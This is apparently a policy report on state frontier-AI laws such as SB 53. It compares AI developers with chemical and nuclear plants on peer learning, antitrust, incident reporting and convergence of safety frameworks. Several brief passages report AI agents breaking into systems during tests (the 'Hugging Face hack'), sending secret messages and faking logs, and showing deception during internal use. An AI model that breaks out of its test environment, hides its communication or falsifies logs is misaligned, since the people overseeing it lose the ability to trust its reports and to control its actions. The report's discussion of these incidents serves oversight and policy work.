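Evaluators can compare firms before and after a legal deadline, but they can easily credit the law with changes firms had already made. EPA launched a voluntary programme for metal-finishing firms in 1998 but measured their progress from 1992. According to Coglianese and Nash, Jason Scott Johnston found that many of the participants' improvements had come before the programme began. An evaluator who compared AI developers in 2023 and 2026 would make a similar mistake, because several developers voluntarily published safety policies between those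 years.

The method works better for a change that no other law or promise required at the time. Illinois's audit may prompt such a change. During 2027, someone could list every commitment in the published frameworks that is specific enough for an auditor to check, then count how many remain in 2028. If most developers replaced firm promises with vague ones just before the audits began, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

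A legislature could also create a comparison group by choosing at random which developers are audited first. Illinois gave every large developer the same date, but suppose it had chosen five of ten developers at random for audits in 2028 and left the other five until 2029. There are 252 ways to choose five from ten. If audits had no effect, the chance that all five audited developers would improve more than every unaudited one would be one in 252, or 0.4%. So ten firms can be enough for a valid experiment when the effect is large and consistent. The experiment would still need a good measure of improvement, and the waiting group might prepare early.

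### When knowing each firm is enough

With so few firms, a regulator could learn how each developer makes decisions and judge each on its own record. For many purposes, it might not need averages. For example, it could use logs and interviews to find out whether OpenAI broke its framework during the test that led to the Hugging Face hack, without data from other companies.

Studying a few firms closely can also reveal why a law fails. If a company's safety staff write its framework but the people who approve releases never read it, a few interviews might uncover the problem. A statistical study of thousands of firms would show only that the law had little effect.

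But even a regulator that knows a company well can't rule out luck as the reason for a year without incidents. At the invented rate of 0.5 incidents a year, a developer has a 61% chance of getting through a year without one. If the law halves the rate, the chance rises to 78%. A year without incidents is likely in either case, so it is weak evidence about whether the law works.

Interviews also have limits. Coglianese and Nash warn that managers will say they are committed to the environment whether or not they are, because that is the socially acceptable answer. AI executives have at least as much reason to say they care about safety, so a regulator would have to compare their statements with the company's internal records.

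### From the average plant to one developer

Even if planning laws cut releases by 30% on average, we can't infer from Bennear's result that SB 53 will reduce a particular developer's risk by a similar amount. An average can be precise and still not describe any individual plant. If half the plants cut their releases by 60% and the other half did nothing, the average would be 30%, and studying more plants would only confirm that average.

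Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, surveyed 35,000 American manufacturing plants and found large differences in how they were managed. About 40% of the variation was between plants belonging to the same firm, so knowing who owned a plant was not enough to tell how it was run.

The effects of pollution-prevention programmes vary too. Bui's average fall of about 12% combines a 24% fall in states that adopted their programmes early and a 5% fall in states that adopted them late. Ranson and colleagues found that changing raw materials cut releases of the targeted chemicals substantially, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. A forecast for a single plant would need to account for when its state adopted a programme and what changes the plant made.

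AI developers also differ from plants in ways that could make planning rules more or less effective. Carrigan and Harrington note that larger firms may benefit more from planning, and the AI laws cover some of the largest companies in the world. SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its plan, which Massachusetts does not require of its plants. But a plant that uses less solvent saves money, while a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival. Several participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe doubted that planning rules alone could lead to such expensive changes.

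Bennear's study is reasonable evidence that requiring firms to plan can change what they do, at least for a few years. It gives no basis for using the 30% figure for Anthropic or Meta, or for expecting the effect on routine pollution to apply to rare disasters.

An average is also a poorer guide to total harm when one firm can cause most of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the law, nine of them halve that risk, while the tenth races to catch up and lets its risk rise to 7%. The typical developer's risk has halved, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year has risen from about 10% to 11%.

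## Peer learning among thousands of plants and among a few rivals

A developer whose safety practice falls behind its rivals' might catch up by copying them. Peer learning of this kind takes four steps. Something goes wrong at one firm, the firm discloses it in useful detail, someone at another firm sees that it could happen there too, and that firm changes what it does. If any step fails, nobody learns, so the steps multiply:

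lessons adopted per year = incidents elsewhere × share disclosed × share relevant × share acted on

The table applies this to one plant and one developer. It uses the earlier example's invented incident rates of 0.01 a year per plant and 0.5 a year per developer. The percentages are also invented.

| | One of 11,740 plants | One of ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents elsewhere each year | 117 | 4.5 |
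| Share disclosed in useful detail | 10% | 20% |
| Share relevant to this firm | 5% | 80% |
| Share of those acted on | 50% | 50% |
| Lessons adopted each year | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The plant has 26 times as many incidents to learn from as the developer, but most of them happen in processes it does not use. Each adopts about one lesson every three years. With other percentages, either group could learn much more than the other, so the number of firms alone does not determine which one does.

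The last step, putting lessons into practice, depends more on money and management than on the number of companies. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked among offshore oil and gas workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011). Many of the same companies operated in both places, so they already knew how to work more safely. The commission attributed the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture.

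### How plants learn from one another

If every plant under EPA's Risk Management Program read every other plant's risk plan, they would do about 138 million readings in total, so large groups need someone to sort the information first.

Plants can learn something from one another's accident records, because researchers can look for patterns in the histories that thousands of plants send to EPA. But an entry recording only that ammonia escaped is of little use to an engineer who needs to know which valve failed and why. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, has provided some of that detail by investigating serious accidents and publishing reports that name the plant and explain the causes.

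Trade bodies add some pressure to act. The chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in Canada in 1985, after the Bhopal disaster. The American Chemistry Council can expel members that do not comply, but the oil spill commission cited research suggesting that informal pressure mattered more, with executives of leading firms pressing lagging firms at industry meetings. This pressure requires executives who know one another, so even an industry with thousands of plants may do some of its learning among a fairly small group of large companies.

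Consultants and state advisers carry ideas between plants that have no direct contact. A planner in Massachusetts who works for several plants can recommend to one plant what worked at another, without naming the other plant. The state's 1989 act also created the Toxics Use Reduction Institute at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, which trains planners and tests safer substitutes, and an Office of Technical Assistance, whose staff visit plants confidentially. The federal government has supported similar work through regional information centres and joint research with industries such as dry cleaning, where most firms are too small to pay for their own research.

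### Did the advice spread to plants in other states?

In the Brandeis University working paper *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) tested whether advice given to plants in one state also reduced pollution in other states. They followed 6,486 manufacturing plants that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory every year from 1988 to 2003.

For each plant and year, the study calculated the share of out-of-state plants in the same industry that were in states offering technical assistance or educational outreach. If a paint factory in Ohio cleaned up as more paint factories elsewhere gained access to advice, the advice might have reached Ohio too. A second measure counted only plants in bordering states. The analysis also controlled for the programme in the plant's own state.

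Being in the same industry mattered much more than being nearby. A plant's releases were about 10% lower when the share of plants in its industry with access to advice rose by ten percentage points, but only about 1% lower when the share in bordering states rose by the same amount.

The link was strongest in states that adopted their own programme after 1990, where a ten-point rise went with releases about 18% lower. The state's own programme had no statistically significant effect there. Bui and Kapon suggest that plants in these states may have learned about pollution prevention mainly through ideas from the earlier states. For chemicals not regulated under the Clean Air Act, the link weakened over time, at an estimated rate that would have ended it after about 16 years.

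The researchers did not observe plants learning from one another. They measured how many of a plant's peers had access to advice. Because 48 states had adopted some kind of programme by May 1991, much of the variation probably comes from a few early years, when some industries may have been cleaning up for other reasons. The researchers checked their main result by assigning each state a false, earlier adoption date and found no effect, as expected. They report no similar check for the spillovers.

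Some of the apparent learning may also have happened within companies. If an owner copied an improvement from its New Jersey plant to its Ohio plant, the study would count a spillover even though no other firm had learned anything. The results are decent evidence that useful practices spread within an industry, but weaker evidence that rivals learned from one another.

State technical assistance also cut releases by about 20%, but only for chemicals that the Clean Air Act did not already regulate. Plants seem to have used advice most where no rule specified what to do. AI developers are in a similar position because the state AI laws let them choose their own methods.

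### What ten developers can learn from one another

Ten developers could each read the other nine's frameworks directly, for a total of 90 readings. The material is also likely to be relevant to their own work. For example, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their models' break-ins in 2026, any developer that had not yet checked its own test environments had good reason to do so.

But a framework describes what a company intends to do, and a rival learns more from what went wrong at that company. The details that would help the rival avoid the same failure, such as how the company trained the model or monitored its agents, may also help the rival compete.

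Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers probably do too little exploratory safety research, because the company that pays for it bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit. Making it easier for rivals to learn from each other therefore weakens the commercial reason to do the research. Trout favours compulsory insurance as a remedy and works for a company that insures AI products, but economists use much the same argument to justify public research grants.

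Employees spread knowledge when they change jobs, whether or not their employers want them to. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, as Trout notes, so a safety researcher can leave one developer and immediately join a rival. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft during a dispute over who should run the company. A researcher who leaves is not allowed to take confidential documents, but will remember which safeguards failed. This learning is haphazard, because researchers choose jobs for the pay and the work and may not join the developer that most needs their help.

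### Why removing names does not protect a small group

Companies may report more freely if nobody can identify them. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymous yearly incident summaries that leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Suppose the summary mentions one incident, and any of five developers could have had it. An outsider who guesses at random will name the right developer one time in five. Each of the four uninvolved developers can rule itself out, so it will guess right one time in four.

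Any detail in the summary makes it easier to guess which developer had the incident. If readers learn that it happened during a test of hacking ability, and they know that one developer runs three times as many of those tests as each of the others, they can guess that developer and be right about 43% of the time. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, which slightly increases the number of possible developers. By contrast, a detail that ruled out 99% of 11,740 plants would still leave 117.

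Officials can hide the developer's identity only by removing details that engineers at other companies need. Those engineers would not learn what to check from a line recording one case of deception during internal use. The line could also arrive almost a year late, when the models involved might be obsolete.

Developers may learn more from an incident report that names the company. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face hack named OpenAI and described its agents' secret messages and faked logs, so another developer could search its own systems for the same behaviour. But such openness can lead to legal trouble, as OpenAI's subpoenas showed.

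### What nuclear plants did after Three Mile Island

The small group of utilities that ran American nuclear plants found a way to share embarrassing information with each other. Industry officials said that before 1979, each utility worked in isolation. In March of that year, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members and spread what they learned.

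The owners acted because an accident at one plant could hurt all of them. Trout, quoting Joseph Rees's history of the industry, calls them "hostages of each other". The public and regulators had turned against nuclear power as a whole, including well-run plants. The nuclear-power writer Devanney adds a financial reason. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers, the owners of the other plants must help pay the rest.

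INPO describes its current work in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its 22 members are all the organisations licensed to operate or build commercial nuclear plants in the United States. It has about 375 staff, or roughly seven for each of the country's 54 plants, and a budget of about $110 million, or $5 million per member.

A full peer review brings 18 to 25 experts to a plant, and a smaller team visits two years later, before the next full review. The reviewers watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, where they can, observe refuelling and start-ups. Many are engineers and managers from other plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and others join its staff for 18 to 24 months. They take what they learn back to their own plants, so the industry organises the sharing of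 knowledge, whereas AI developers leave it to people changing jobs.

INPO members must report the most urgent events within six business days. INPO analyses them and sends out lessons at four levels. Recommendations at the top two levels are compulsory, and reviewers later check whether each plant has acted on them.

In autumn 2016, for example, INPO noticed that operators at several plants were making basic errors more often. Over the next two years it sent teams on more than 20 visits to watch operators in training and at work, and it issued a report with recommendations. INPO credits these measures with a lasting improvement. INPO follows a lesson through all four steps, while a planning law usually stops at disclosure.

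INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The oil spill commission described how the 26 chief executives learned the results in 2011. At a yearly conference, INPO's president gathered them in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s.

INPO removes a site's name when it posts lessons for the rest of the industry. But with so few plants, it relies mainly on keeping the information from outsiders, including the public. The executives know exactly whose plant did badly.

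The industry's mutual insurer, which the utilities own, sees INPO's evaluations and charges less to insure plants with better grades. It also expects policyholders to belong to INPO. A utility that ignored its peers could therefore pay more for insurance or lose its cover.

INPO gained this authority over time. Some members challenged it during INPO's first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, and the industry responded by making it stronger. The decisive test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered the plant to shut, an industry panel condemned the owner's recovery plan, and by 1988 several of the owner's top executives had lost their jobs.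 Peer pressure took more than three years to succeed and needed help from a regulator that could close the plant.

American nuclear plants have become much safer since INPO began. By 2011, collective radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its 1980s level, and automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. INPO probably contributed to this, but federal regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, and no group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned the rigour of some inspections and whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

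A shared fate can also give firms a reason to hide failures. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, Trout writes, and the case ended abruptly. Owners inspected one another because they feared public anger, and the same fear made them want to keep the evidence out of court.

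### Which of these conditions do AI developers share?

AI developers are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, and rich enough to pay for inspections. At INPO's rate of $5 million per member, a similar body for ten developers would cost $50 million a year. The developers also build similar systems, so a problem at one is often worth checking for at the others.

Frontier AI developers share only some of the consequences of one another's failures. Trout argues that a serious AI accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did, and that developers will need to police one another to earn public trust. That is plausible for a catastrophe, but a rival may gain from a smaller failure. A business that loses confidence in one developer's model can switch to another's fairly easily, whereas most households in the 1980s had to buy electricity from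 their local utility. Competition does not rule out sharing safety information, since some American utilities now compete and still share it through INPO, but they began sharing when they had much less to lose by helping one another.

AI technology also changes faster. The oil spill commission considered whether offshore drilling could copy INPO and found that nuclear plants had the advantage of fixed sites and a few known designs. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the commission that his industry kept moving to new sites and introducing new equipment. Michael Bromwich, the federal official in charge of offshore drilling, warned that oil companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see their confidential technology. AI developers could make a stronger case for both objections. For example, an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic might learn more about its next model than about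 its safety practices.

No mutual insurer requires AI developers to accept inspections. Trout proposes that Congress or the states make developers carry insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a mutual that they own together. The mutual could inspect its members and fund research that benefits all of them. Its premiums would be hard to set, since there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. Insurance alone may also not be enough, since nuclear plants had liability insurance from a commercial insurer before the accident at Three Mile Island.

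The largest difference is the regulator behind the scheme. INPO makes sure that any breach of federal rules it finds reaches the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant. The state AI offices have no comparable power. The oil spill commission cited an example from finance as a warning. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices.

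### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that developers founded in July 2023, is the AI industry's closest equivalent to INPO. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, one of the five developers that most clearly pass SB 53's thresholds, was not a member.

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Threats include attempts to break into a developer's systems or manipulate its models. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting autonomously.

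The members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. This is probably the easiest information for rivals to share. A jailbreak that works on one model may work on another, and reporting an attack by outsiders is less embarrassing for a company than reporting a mistake by its own managers. A badly designed test environment, or a warning that staff overlooked, fits these three categories less well.

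Sharing is voluntary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The Forum has not announced anything like INPO's inspections, grades or compulsory recommendations. It helps members disclose problems and find the relevant ones, but each company decides whether to act.

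The state laws do not fill that gap. The Frontier Model Forum, in slides prepared for the federal standards agency NIST, describes incident reporting as typically going one way, from industry to the authorities. SB 53 does not require California to share what it learns from reports with other developers before the yearly summary. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has asked for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information voluntarily, including with governments.

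### Can rivals cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law?

The Forum took 20 months from its launch to reach its agreement, and the companies' lawyers helped decide what it could cover. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is unlikely to restrain trade. Agreeing with a rival to delay a new model is much riskier, because competition might have given customers the model sooner.

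Many useful exchanges fall between the two. Suppose one developer warns the others that a training method makes models deceptive, and all of them stop using it. Each may have decided on its own, but a plaintiff could allege that they agreed to stop. The risk is greater in a small industry, because a few companies that supply most of the market can restrict what customers get. A dozen of the 11,740 chemical plants could share what they know about valves without anyone suspecting that they controlled the market.

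Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that developers need a third party, either a government body or a private one, to pass safety information between them. An intermediary can remove prices, release dates and other commercial details from a warning before passing it on. But using an intermediary doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful, and competitors can still collude through a trade body.

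In September 2026, two weeks after state legislators called for a safety pact, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The complaint concerns the slowdown, so it does not directly threaten the sharing of jailbreaks or incident reports, but it may make company lawyers more cautious about both.

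Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the federal government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, since companies can already exchange a good deal of technical information, but a joint decision to hold back a model would carry much less legal risk with a waiver.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. As a precedent, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Similar guidance on AI could give examples of what developers may share, and regulators could revise it as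 the technology changes.

Guidance tells companies when the government is unlikely to sue, but it does not bind the courts or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who brought the September lawsuit. An exemption from Congress could stop such suits, but a loosely drafted one might also protect an agreement that kept out new competitors or spared the largest developers from having to improve their products.

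Legislators could avoid part of this problem by requiring developers to send detailed incident reports to a regulator, which would then warn the other developers. Reporting required by law is not an agreement between rivals. California already receives incident reports, though its narrow definition of an incident limits what it could pass on.

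## How a small group's safety norms converge

Safety norms converge when firms' safety documents or practices become more alike, whether that makes them stricter or weaker. AI developers can influence one another without sharing confidential information, because each can read and copy the others' published frameworks.

Developers that publish similar safety documents may still follow different practices. Two developers could publish the same sentence about testing a model's hacking ability, but one might assign fifty engineers to the tests for a month while the other assigns two for a weekend.

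Firms can become more alike without becoming safer. Suppose one firm's safety effort is 80 on an invented scale from 0 to 100, and another's is 40. The two would match if the careless firm rose to 80 (levelling up) or if the careful firm sank to 40 (levelling down).

### Law, imitation and shared professions

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. Laws or powerful customers may demand the same practices from all of them. Managers who are unsure what works may imitate a firm that others respect. Professionals with the same training bring the same ideas to different employers. A practice can spread in these ways even if it doesn't work, and a manager who copied it from a respected rival has an excuse if it fails.

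The law causes much of the convergence among chemical plants. Under OSHA's process safety rule, even a refinery and a chlorine repackager keep similar safety files. Imitation seems to happen mostly within an industry, where Bui and Kapon found the strongest signs that advice had spread. Engineers who learned the same methods of hazard analysis and planners licensed by Massachusetts also make plants more alike.

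AI developers began converging before any state required it. METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published its first that September. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports in October 2024. Six months later, OpenAI said it would publish Safeguards Reports alongside its existing Capabilities Reports, as The Decoder reported. The matching names make imitation more likely, though the two companies might have thought of this separately.

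DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become alike faster when their goals are ambiguous and they have few visible examples to copy. AI safety fits both conditions. But having fewer firms does not always mean having fewer examples. Thousands of plants under one federal rule may have fewer designs to choose from than a dozen AI companies that each write their own.

### What comparisons of company policies found

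METR checked the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025 for nine common elements. The last column of the table covers only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), the developers that most clearly pass SB 53's thresholds.

| Element | Of all twelve policies | Of those five |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 5 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 5 |
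| Safeguards on released models | 12 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 4 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 4 |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 4 |
| Accountability | 12 | 5 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | 5 |

The five developers had 42 of 45 possible elements, and all three missing elements were xAI's. The other seven companies had 47 of 63, or 75%. The leading developers had agreed on most of the headings before SB 53 took effect and California could fine them for leaving one out.

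Some of the policies also used similar wording. Anthropic set a threshold for models that could help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make weapons. OpenAI's threshold referred to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft's to someone with an education in science or engineering. Eleven of the twelve policies covered biological or chemical weapons, but only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's covered manipulation.

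METR checked whether each policy included each element, without grading how demanding it was. Accountability, for example, appears in all twelve policies but can mean very different things. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but company leaders can reject its advice. In its current policy, Anthropic promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

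Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded the frameworks, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. One reviewer objected that xAI's framework named neither a decision-maker nor an oversight body, and said this left its thresholds effectively non-binding.

The index also gives a rough idea of what companies do in practice, because its overall grade covers matters such as testing and past incidents. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, Meta's rose from D to D+, and xAI's fell from D to F. The gap between the best and the worst widened despite the fuller frameworks. Small changes in grade may mean little, since the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions. The grades are also based mostly on what companies disclose.

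Laws have converged along with company policies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, compares six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code for AI developers, the commitments from the Seoul summit and a legislative proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish the framework. They differ on whether to require outside evaluators and which harms to cover.

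CSIS also found that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. When a developer's framework resembles SB 53, it is therefore hard to tell whether the developer was obeying the law or California modelled the law on existing frameworks.

Developers still disagree about how much power a government should have over them. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal evaluator that could not block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

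### One document for the law, another for the company

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would be its legal document, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI made a similar division between its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, and its *Preparedness Framework*, which remains, according to OpenAI (2026), the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

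The documents define the harm they aim to prevent differently. This report relies on the Future of Life Institute's account of the definitions in Anthropic's compliance framework and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| Document | Status | Harm it aims to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Voluntary | The most severe, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |
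| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Voluntary | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Legal | Large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Legal | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident |

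The voluntary definitions differ, but the legal ones nearly match and use SB 53's figures. This is the clearest sign of legal pressure in any of the frameworks. The legal documents also share phrases. Both judge the risk remaining after safeguards by the "scale and probability of harm" and include "appropriate safety margins".

OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's SB 53. If a stricter promise appears only in the separate *Preparedness Framework*, the state attorney general probably cannot enforce it unless OpenAI made a misleading statement about it.

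The two OpenAI documents also use different triggers. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. The legal document bars release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". Both leave a lot to OpenAI's judgement, but an outsider could more easily check whether a model had reached a stated capability level than whether its remaining risk was acceptable.

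OpenAI's compliance with SB 53 was disputed before it published its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman had said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Anyone making a similar claim about a newer model would have to start from the framework.

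One reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that a company's lawyers would remove many ambitious promises if each one could lead to a penalty. A voluntary policy lets the company aim higher than the law requires and revise its commitments as it learns.

A developer can also weaken its safety commitments. Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that the law would ensure developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped a central commitment. It did so openly and gave its reasons, but SB 53's rule on justifying changes applies only to the framework the law requires.

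### The EU Code of Practice as a template

Some of the resemblance between the legal documents comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can choose to sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what their model can do, including at least one it has not reached.

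OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU, so European requirements appear in a document that California can enforce. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons, and loss of control.

It also has a category for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not track it, but EU rules cover it. This is good evidence that an outside body changed what a developer wrote. There is less evidence that the developer's practice changed. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

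Developers can also start from a model framework hosted by METR (2025), which is built on the EU code and includes example methods for several of the code's measures. Adapting it could save a small company months of work, but the company's framework would then resemble those of others that did the same.

Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but its April 2026 framework added loss of control as a risk. SB 53 and several rivals' policies already covered it by then, so Meta could have been responding to the law or copying its competitors.

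### Can ten firms set their own standard?

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". In a group of ten developers, those that must follow the consensus also largely create it. If they all cut back on testing, each could truthfully report that it followed industry practice.

A single firm also affects the average much more in a small group. If one of ten developers cut its safety effort by 20 points on the invented scale, the group's average would fall by 2 points. If one of the 11,740 plants under EPA's programme did the same, the average would fall by less than 0.002 points.

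SB 53 uses the terms "best practice" and "consensus" without explaining how to reconcile them. If best practice means what the best firm does, one careful developer can raise the standard for everyone. But a consensus requires broader agreement, so the least willing firms can keep the standard low.

Plants face a version of the same problem. OSHA requires their equipment to follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and industry bodies write many of the standards that define those practices. But these bodies can learn from decades of accidents at thousands of sites, and few owners are large enough to change a standard alone.

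Developers do not write all their own standards. Besides industry best practice, the influences OpenAI lists on its legal framework include frontier safety laws, METR's original proposal, an international standard for managing AI (ISO 42001) and a risk-management framework from NIST. The EU code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as one that "goes beyond best practice", so matching competitors is not enough.

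Outside bodies seem to have influenced which risks developers cover more than how much risk they accept. ISO 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI but does not specify when a model becomes too dangerous to release. The EU code requires thresholds but lets each developer propose its own. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that developers' thresholds were rarely quantitative, so outsiders could seldom tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The circularity is therefore a serious problem for how much risk developers accept, and a smaller one for which risks they cover.

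### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safeguard commitments are conditional. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder noted that overall risk must not increase as a result. The April 2025 version was still current in June 2026.

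The condition may offer less protection than it seems, because the rival's release has already raised the risk. Suppose the first unsafe model creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each further unsafe model adds 0.2 percentage points. Nine other developers could each argue that their model made little difference, but together they would nearly triple the risk, to 2.8%.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. If Anthropic could not immediately put the required safeguards in place, the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

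Anthropic (2026), which announced the rewritten policy on 24 February, argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused development to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

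The change was less abrupt than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, notes that earlier versions of the policy included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

The July 2026 version, 3.4, contains three commitments that depend on rivals. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

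| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no rival will soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay as needed |
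| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The last commitment tends to raise safety standards, since Anthropic has a reason to adopt any better safeguard a competitor finds. But the table leaves out what may be the most important case in a close race, a rival that is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the table, but it does not promise to.

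The commitment about strong safety measures applies less often as the number of rivals grows, because a single careless rival can cancel it. If each of four rivals independently had a 90% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it 66% of the time. With nine rivals, the figure would be 39%. A promise that depended on thousands of other firms would almost never apply.

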